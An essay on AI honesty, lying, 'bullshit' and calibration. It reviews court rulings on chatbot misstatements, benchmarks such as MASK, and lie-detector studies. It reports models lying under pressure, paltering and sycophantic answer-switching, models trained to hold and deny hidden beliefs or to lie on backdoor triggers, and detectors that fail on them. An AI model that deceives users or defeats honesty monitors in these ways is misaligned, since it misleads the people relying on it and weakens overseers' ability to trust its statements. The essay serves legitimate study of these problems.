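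Responsibility may also be spread over several parties. *Accountability for large language models in health care* imagines a patient who follows a chatbot's advice and is harmed by a delayed diagnosis. The paper gives each party a plausible defence: the clinician didn't write the advice, the health authority approved the tool for a less risky use, and the vendor disclaimed clinical liability. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this pattern "mutual deflection". A plausible defence can still be weak, since the health authority, for instance, could have checked how people were using the tool.

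Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's influence and denies that sharing responsibility dilutes it. Users also bear some responsibility. In research announced by the University of Oxford (2023), Sven Nyholm and John Danaher say it seems appropriate to hold users responsible for carelessness in checking generated text. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* deserve this criticism more than a litigant without a lawyer, because checking citations was their job.

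### What courts have decided

In a 2013 paper, Nickel imagined an airline that refuses to honour its ticketing system's agreements because the system had used old prices. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's message had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

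Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal described this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal regarded the chatbot as just part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

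The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed this duty because Moffatt was its customer. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

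The decision doesn't say what precautions would have been enough. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

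A Munich court went further in June 2026, holding Google responsible for defamation in an AI-generated summary shown with its search results. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the summary had linked some publishers with fraud because it confused them with other companies. Connor, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, adds that the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final.

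Google argued that it had not adopted other people's content as its own. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that the law protects platforms that passively pass on third-party information until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court replied that the summary was a new, independent statement by Google, not just a set of links. PC Gamer, relying on a translation of the judgment, reports that one reason the court gave was that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling and quote its description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

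The Munich ruling comes close to proxy assertion, because it treats the summary as Google's own statement although presumably nobody at Google had approved it. *Moffatt* doesn't rely on a proxy speaker, since it treats the chatbot's message like any other text on the airline's website. Neither decision depended on the machine having beliefs or being responsible for anything.

Löhr says that to fill a responsibility gap with a new law is to acknowledge that the gap existed. But the tribunal and the court applied existing law on misrepresentation and defamation. That suggests there was no gap in legal responsibility, though it leaves open whether anyone had vouched for the statements to Moffatt or Google's users.

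The litigant might have a harder case than either claimant. The Munich publishers had not relied on the summary, so the fact that readers could have checked it did not defeat their claim. The litigant did rely on the chatbot, and under the test in *Moffatt* that reliance has to be reasonable. A warning beside the chat box could count against the litigant, especially if the chatbot was free and general-purpose and the litigant was not a customer of its developer. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot was on a law firm's website.

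American defamation law also requires the defendant to be at fault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a claim that Google's chatbot Bard had defamed him, including with false accusations of sexual assault. The judge did not find Google liable. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that the law measures fault by what the defendant knew or should have taken care to find out, and that an algorithm can't have the required state of mind. Courts may therefore ask whether the company designed or trained the model recklessly, or failed to correct a false statement after someone reported it. By that standard, if a developer learns on Monday that its chatbot is giving the wrong appeal deadline and does nothing, it is more clearly at fault for the chatbot's answers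 on Tuesday.

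## Which standards of honesty make sense for a model

A court deciding whether a company was at fault can ask what its staff knew, but a litigant who calls the chatbot's answer of "30 days" dishonest seems to be complaining about the chatbot itself. People use "dishonest" for several different faults, some of which require much more of a speaker than others.

Truthfulness is saying what is true and avoiding what is false. Honesty is saying what one believes and not trying to create beliefs one takes to be false. If the chatbot's internal states mark 30 days as the true deadline, its answer is untruthful but honest. Philosophers usually start by defining lying as saying something one believes to be false so that the hearer will believe it. Deception can also use a true statement. For example, the debt collectors' chatbot would deceive the litigant if it represented this court's deadline as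 14 days but truthfully answered "Most courts allow 30 days" so that the litigant would file too late.

Honesty can also be a virtue of character. Someone with this virtue cares about the truth and tells it even when a lie would be easier and nobody would find out.

| Standard | What it requires of the speaker | Can it apply without moral agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Statements that are true or false | Yes: even a printed timetable can fail it |
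| Honesty | Beliefs, or states close enough to beliefs | Yes |
| Not lying | A belief, and the aim of getting someone to accept the opposite | Yes: a child of four can lie |
| Not deceiving | The aim, or perhaps only the function, of creating false beliefs | Yes: a plover that feigns a broken wing deceives a fox |
| Honesty as a virtue | A lasting concern for the truth | Only in part |

To lie, a model would need a belief and an aim, but not moral responsibility. We usually blame liars, but when a four-year-old eats a biscuit and says she hasn't, we can tell she is lying before we decide how much blame she deserves.

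Part of the virtue of honesty could apply to a model. A model might say what it believes in a wide range of situations, including those that reward it for saying something else, and testers can measure whether it does. But we praise honest people because their honesty shows what they care about. A model that cares about nothing could have the habit of saying what it believes without having the virtue.

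### The proposal to require truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness instead of honesty. An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world, but checking honesty requires comparing them with the system's beliefs, and people disagree about what it means for an AI system to believe something. Laws against fraud and perjury often depend on an intention to deceive, which is just as hard to establish in a machine.

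The other argument Evans and colleagues make concerns incentives. Suppose a firm profits when its chatbot states a false deadline, and a regulator checks only for honesty. The firm then has a reason to train the chatbot to believe the false deadline, because it will then pass the check. They call this "strategic delusion", and a test for truthfulness would catch it.

No system can be right every time, so they propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. If comparable chatbots would have looked up the court's rule, the answer "30 days" is negligent. This standard only compares one system with others, as an inspector might compare a car's brakes with those of similar cars, even though "negligent" usually describes a person who should have taken more care. The standard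 can also rise as systems improve.

Evans and colleagues define a lie without reference to intention, as a false statement that has been strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. A sales chatbot would lie in this sense if its training rewarded whatever closed a sale and it told customers that a leaky tent was waterproof. This definition is close to the idea that a model's function depends on what its training rewarded.

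"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) argues that society could demand more truthfulness from machines than from people, because monitoring a machine costs less and its freedom to lie matters less. The paper also warns that somebody has to decide what is true, and that a government could take control of that process and use it for censorship or propaganda. It therefore calls for rules that prevent egregious falsehoods but leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories.

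### What a truthfulness rule misses

Evans and colleagues say that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. That is plausible if honesty only requires a system to say what it believes, since a system could hardly avoid every falsehood without keeping track of what is true. It is much less plausible if honesty also forbids misleading people with true statements.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use "paltering" to mean misleading people with true statements, as when a financial assistant says a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out its high risks. In a simulated shop, they measured how much worse people's purchases turned out after different kinds of misleading answer. After they trained the assistant to satisfy users, paltering lowered the study's measure of how well a purchase suited the buyer by 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unsupported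 claims. Before that training, the two had done about equal harm. A rule against false statements would therefore not have covered the more harmful practice.

Ignoring sincerity also makes it harder to see why a chatbot goes wrong. Two chatbots might each give the wrong deadline in 5% of cases. One has poor information about small courts. The other represents the right deadline every time but states a longer one when the litigant owes money to the chatbot's operator. They get the same score for truthfulness, but better data would help only the first, and a litigant who owes the operator money has far more reason to avoid the second.

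Some statements are also too hard to check against the facts, and Evans and colleagues expect AI systems' statements to become harder for people to check as the systems become more capable. If no human can assess a system's scientific claim, evaluators may still be able to find out whether the system itself represents the claim as true. Sincerity therefore seems worth measuring alongside truthfulness, and Evans and colleagues allow that later standards might include it.

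### Whether chatbots produce bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or honest mistakes. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is doing. For example, a student who talks confidently in class about a book he hasn't read may say nothing false, but he only wants to sound as if he knows it.

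Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker who is indifferent to whether a statement is true produces bullshit.
2. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
3. If ChatGPT does have intentions, they are to produce convincing, human-like text, so it is still indifferent to truth.
4. So ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit, including the true ones.

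Hicks and his co-authors call this "soft" bullshit because it does not require an intention to mislead anyone. In "hard" bullshit, the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are up to. Hicks and his co-authors suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit too, because its function is to seem like a normal conversation partner.

The second step is vulnerable because a rock has no intentions either, and nobody thinks rocks are indifferent to the truth in any interesting way. Hicks and his co-authors reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, is designed to produce text that looks like a statement. That difference is real, but it concerns the machine's design, not its attitude. One could therefore leave attitude out of the definition and say that a machine bullshits when it answers a factual question without any process that checks whether the answer is true. A chatbot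 that made up "30 days" would be bullshitting, but one that first checked the court's website would not, even if the website was out of date.

The third step fits a model that has only learned to continue text. It fits less well if the developers also rewarded correct answers, or if the model looks up sources before answering.

Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to the label "bullshit" and asks for memorable concepts that identify specific problems with AI output or its use, rather than a blanket moral judgement. The litigant's case supports this. If every answer is bullshit, including "Paris is the capital of France", the word doesn't help anyone decide which answers to distrust.

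Liang and colleagues keep Frankfurt's idea but treat indifference as a matter of degree. They estimate the probability a model assigns to each claim, record whether it asserts or denies the claim, and calculate the correlation, r, between the two. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|.

Suppose a shop's chatbot gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of supporting 5G. If it says that the first two support 5G and the others don't, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it says that only the first and last support 5G, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its statements are uncorrelated with its beliefs. A chatbot that always says the opposite of what it believes also scores about 0.01. This matches Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, pays attention to the truth.

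Liang and colleagues then trained small Llama models on user satisfaction ratings, and the index rose by about 0.29. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of cases in which one model said the product had it rose from 11.8% before the training to 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its estimates of what was true changed much less than its statements.

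These were small models, now several generations old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the numbers. But they count against the claim that all chatbot output is equally bullshit, since the same model became much more indifferent to truth after the training. Hicks and his co-authors are still right that bullshit is a separate category, because a model can state something without lying or making an honest mistake. Rewarding a model for pleasing people can make such statements more common. The index can measure this without assuming that the model is a moral agent.

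### How researchers separate a lie from an error

To tell whether a false answer is a lie, researchers first need to know how the model answers without pressure to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 1,500 examples written by people. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a "pressure prompt" that pushes the model to misstate it.

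The researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then identifies what the tested model said about the fact under pressure, and a program compares that statement with the belief. In the litigant's case, a model that says 14 days when asked neutrally but 30 days when working for debt collectors has lied, while one that says 30 days both times has made an error. A model that avoids the question or has no consistent belief has done neither.

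Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before, all of which developers have since replaced. Of the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

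Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. A model cannot lie on this test unless it has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. A small model that gives a different answer each time is scored as not lying, but this doesn't show that it is honest.

The researchers also checked their verdicts by asking GPT-4o, in a follow-up without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the test identifies falsehoods the model can recognise as false.

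MASK is weakest on intention, which Ren and colleagues wrote into the scenarios instead of measuring. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the test's six kinds of pressure prompt, some of which ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. A ghostwriter who drafts a false press release helps her client lie, but she doesn't lie to the client, who knows it is false. MASK counts both helping a user lie and lying to the user as lying. That makes sense for measuring harm, but a company worried about chatbots lying to its customers would want separate figures for the two.

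Another method is to ask a model about its own answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. Models often gave their deceptive answers high ratings for defence but low ratings for correctness. When readers compared two deceptive answers, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating.

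A model's low rating for the truth of its own answer was a good sign of deception. The ratings detected deception with a score of up to 0.99 when the researchers had told the model to give a false answer, and up to 0.89 when they hadn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the method partly failed on models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be true. They may have come to believe the answers, as in Evans and colleagues' strategic delusion, or they may have learned to give a high rating along with the false answer. Asad and colleagues note that such reports do not directly show what a model believes.

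### Models whose beliefs researchers have checked

A lie detector for models is hard to test without some models that are definitely lying, so researchers often train models to lie. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the words as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

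They therefore trained 13 models of their own whose hidden beliefs showed up in other tasks. One assumes that every user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée" and mentions in its written reasoning that the user is female. When a user asks directly, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender but should deny it, then answers that it has no information. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives a model, but the translation is separate evidence that this model uses the belief it denies.

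Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. Two were probes that read a model's internal states, one used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the model's written reasoning. When they instructed ordinary models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning were typically right 81 to 85% of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50% (no better than guessing) and 65%, while the detector that read the reasoning reached 82%.

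That last figure overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers had chosen models whose lies were visible in their reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid. Showing that a model is lying requires detecting its real belief, so researchers can only test detectors on lies that somebody can already detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful as one tool among several.

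Flattery is another difficult case. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science questions, then asked them again after a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Probes trained on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked well on one another's material but scored only about 0.55 on these switched answers, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all the material together did well on all of it, so the model's internal states contained a usable signal.

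Some of the switched answers may not have been lies. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics tells you that the answer is A, that is a reason to think it is A. A model that changes its belief and its answer for this reason is being honest, even if it is too trusting. Comparing a neutral answer with a later one reveals a lie only if the model's belief has stayed the same, so Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence.

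### Whose belief counts when a model plays a part

All these tests use the model's ordinary answers as evidence of what it believes. But a language model can play a conspiracy theorist as readily as a climate scientist, and the helpful assistant that users normally talk to is also a character that training produced.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the matter by definition. They count as the model's belief whatever the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Any statement that contradicts this is a lie, even if it fits the part the model is playing. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth.

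Many of the eight existing probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, and three further tests suggested why. In one, the model played a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, so agreeing with the character meant being wrong. In another, the false answer was the more likely continuation. In the third, only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests, so some "truth" probes may partly detect obedience or likelihood. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three.

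Under the definition used by von Klinski and colleagues, a model lies if a user asks to talk to a medieval astronomer and it says that the Sun goes round the Earth. This is odd, because an actor who said the same on stage would not be lying. They accept that such cases are not clear examples of deception, but include them because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. That is a good reason to check for truthfulness, but it doesn't show that the model was dishonest.

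It seems better to ask which speaker the user thinks is talking. Someone who requested the astronomer knows it is a pretence. But suppose the debt collectors instruct their chatbot to play "Sam, a court clerk who believes every deadline is 30 days" and don't tell the litigant. Sam's belief doesn't excuse the chatbot's answer, because the litigant expects information rather than a performance. The answer should be compared with what the default assistant believes. We may be able to judge honesty this way without settling whether the default assistant is the model's real self, just as we hold a company's spokesperson to what the company knows without asking whether the company has a true self.

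### What developers ask for in writing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard than most people follow. It says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out white lies and paltering, which is deliberately creating a false impression with true statements. The constitution doesn't make honesty an absolute rule, but it comes close. The rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay or play the astronomer on request without breaking them.

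In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. The 2025 versions prohibited the model from misleading users by lying or withholding important information. Users could waive this rule, but a business that built a product on the model could not order it to lie to them. Those versions treated honesty as something the model owed to the user, whereas the constitution treats it more as part of Claude's character. Under the constitution, a user's permission therefore seems to matter only when it means a statement is no longer a sincere assertion.

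The debt collectors' chatbot would violate both documents, and a tester can apply either one without first settling whether a model is morally responsible. The documents differ more in whom they address. Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read. It gives reasons for its rules and says Anthropic hopes Claude will be a good and wise agent, while leaving Claude's moral status open. But Anthropic also uses the text in training, so it is a product specification as well. The Model Spec reads more like a description of a product, though the October version relies on the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, and OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. A model that told the truth only because training had rewarded it would meet most of what OpenAI's document asks for but lack the character Anthropic hopes for.

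## What calibration requires and what it leaves out

A model can say exactly what it believes and still be far too sure of it. The litigant's chatbot stated "30 days" without qualification, although it gave that answer in only 55% of trials. Calibration is a match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence p that it uses, a share p of its answers are correct:

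P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong.

### Two calibrated models

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

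ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Grouping answers into bins by confidence can hide calibration errors. If answers given at 61% confidence are right 69% of the time, and an equal number given at 69% are right 61% of the time, the 60–70% bin shows no error.

The Brier score, already used to compare coherent and incoherent credences, needs no bins. For a set of answers, evaluators usually average the squared differences instead of adding them up:

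Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

As before, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 100 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 57 of the 60, 13 of the 40 | 0 | 0.116 |

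For the model that always says 70%, each right answer adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49. The score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21. The model that says either 95% or 32.5% is equally calibrated, since it is right on 57 of the 60 questions where it says 95% and on 13 of the 40 where it says 32.5%, but its score is much lower.

It does better because it separates the answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. Weather forecasters call this resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts, which the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists as reliability (calibration), resolution and uncertainty:

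Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models, because each gets 70% right. The model that always assigns 70% confidence has zero resolution. The model with two levels of confidence has a resolution of 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.7)², or about 0.094, which accounts for the whole difference between the two. A litigant who sees "32.5%" beside a deadline knows to ring the court, but can't tell which deadlines to check if every one is marked "70%".

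### Why exaggeration does not pay

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the probability they actually hold. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of p but reports q. Its expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model assigns a claim probability p, reports q, and is penalized by the squared error of its report, its expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. For a model with a probability of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

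Some other penalties look just as sensible but reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than its square, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

A proper scoring rule does not make a forecaster's probabilities accurate. If a model's actual probability is 0.95 on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, reporting 0.95 still maximizes its expected score as calculated from that probability. But a developer who trains the model on the scores it receives can push its reports towards 0.7.

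### Judging a single answer

If the chatbot had said "I'm 70% sure that the deadline is 30 days", its answer would have been false, but this would not have been evidence of bad calibration, because a well-calibrated model gets about three in ten such answers wrong. Norms of assertion apply to individual statements, whereas calibration is a property of a set of them. Certainty is a special case, because answers given with 100% confidence must all be right for the set to be calibrated, so a single error shows that it is not.

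According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011), whether a degree of belief is calibrated also depends on which other claims count as relevantly similar, and defenders of calibration do not claim that only one grouping is correct. This is the generality problem for reliabilism again. A chatbot can be calibrated on court deadlines as a whole but badly overconfident about those that changed recently, and the litigant's question belongs to both groups.

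A confidence threshold could connect calibration with norms for single statements. Suppose a model may state an answer without qualification only if it is at least 95% confident. The chatbot's answer of "30 days" breaks this rule if its confidence was 55%. The rule is useful when the model is calibrated, because at least 95% of its unqualified statements will then be true. An overconfident model could follow the same rule and be wrong much more often.

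Lotteries are a problem for any threshold short of certainty. If a model may assert whatever is at least 95% likely, it may say "This ticket lost" of any ticket in a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner. With a threshold of 99.99%, the same is true of a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Yet many people think it is wrong to say this without qualification before anyone has announced the result. The model could also say it of every ticket, and one of those statements would be false. Requiring certainty would avoid the problem but would also rule out nearly everything useful that a chatbot could say.

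The same difficulty arises with court deadlines. Suppose that 97 of 100 courts allow 30 days, and one chatbot uses only that statistic, answering "30 days" for every court with 97% confidence. Another chatbot has read every court's rules but misreads three of them, and is also 97% confident in each answer. Both are right about 97 courts, so both are calibrated, and both pass the 95% threshold. Because their confidence is the same, no threshold can separate the chatbot that relies on the odds from the one that has read the rules.

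A threshold therefore sets how many errors to tolerate, but it cannot replace the knowledge norm. Someone who wants more than a low error rate could also require the answer to depend on evidence about the particular court. The chatbot that knows only the general figure could still be honest about the odds and tell the litigant what to check by saying, "Probably 30 days, because most courts allow that, but I haven't seen this court's rule."

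### Three things people call a model's confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes three sources of confidence scores. Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Stated confidence is what the model writes about how sure it is, such as "I'm 80% sure". Hedges such as "I think" can also count as stated confidence.

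The litigant's chatbot might give "30" a token probability of 0.55, answer "30 days" in about 55 of 100 trials, and write that it is 95% sure. Token probability can also differ from agreement across trials, because "30 days" and "thirty days" are the same answer but divide the probability between them. Agreement also depends on the software's settings, since a chatbot that always uses the most probable token gives the same answer every time.

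In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning to measure how often a model's answers agreed. Models that had learned only to predict text were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, provided they answered in a word or a sentence. When about 70% of a model's samples agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with fewer than a billion weights.

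Stated confidence is less reliable, though it is the kind users see. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, all since replaced by newer ones. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Across this whole test, models built to reason before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

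Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can partly cancel out in a mixed test. A model might then look well calibrated overall and still mislead the litigant, whose question is hard.

Some small models' stated confidence is almost useless for judging whether their answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

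It is hard to say whether a model's stated confidence or its token probability is better calibrated, because the token probability depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. That probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and test, changing the text reversed which kind of confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). The models were small, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones.

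Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the belief that best explained their decisions. But a model that reports its belief faithfully is still overconfident if the belief itself is too strong.

### What later training does to calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on text alone can produce calibration. This training uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some of that probability elsewhere would lower its penalty, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

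The explanation works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It often can't when it has to work through a mathematics problem first. When models trained only on text wrote out their reasoning, they were underconfident by the agreement measure. On school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

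Training on ratings or rewards usually has no such built-in pressure towards calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The original and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on people's preferences between answers. One likely cause, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that the models that score answers during training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

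Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself make a model well calibrated. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness, while rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. The mathematics of proper scoring rules predicts this result. Developers can also repair some of the damage after reward training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training a small model to imitate examples, including its own correct reasoning, restored its calibration.

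It is hard to tell how far these findings apply to the leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

### Calibrated probabilities that contradict each other

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still break the rules of probability. Suppose 70 of 100 courts have a 30-day deadline. The model gives "the deadline is 30 days" a probability of 0.9 for 50 courts, 45 of which have that deadline, and 0.5 for the other 50, 25 of which have it. When asked whether the deadline is *not* 30 days, it gives a probability of 0.3 for every court, and 30 of the 100 have a different deadline. Each probability matches its frequency, but the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to 1.2 for each of the first 50 courts and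 0.8 for each of the rest.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested real models for this fault with 480 pairs of questions, each pair asking about a claim and its negation. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when they were read from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated them. Judged by its token probabilities, the model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs. Judged by its stated probabilities, it more often erred by accepting both. For Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was only 0.064, but when it judged three labels separately, exactly one of which was correct, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

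More capable models can pass harder tests. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a web page being up to date. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to a deadline being 30 days if the page is up to date, and 0.2 if it isn't. By the law of total probability, it should assign the 30-day deadline an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for each probability in such calculations in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash and two other models had much larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an evaluator can use them to find doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

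Success on one rule doesn't guarantee success on others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But it failed 29.2% of "dose-response" checks, in which a probability should move steadily in one direction as some factor increases.

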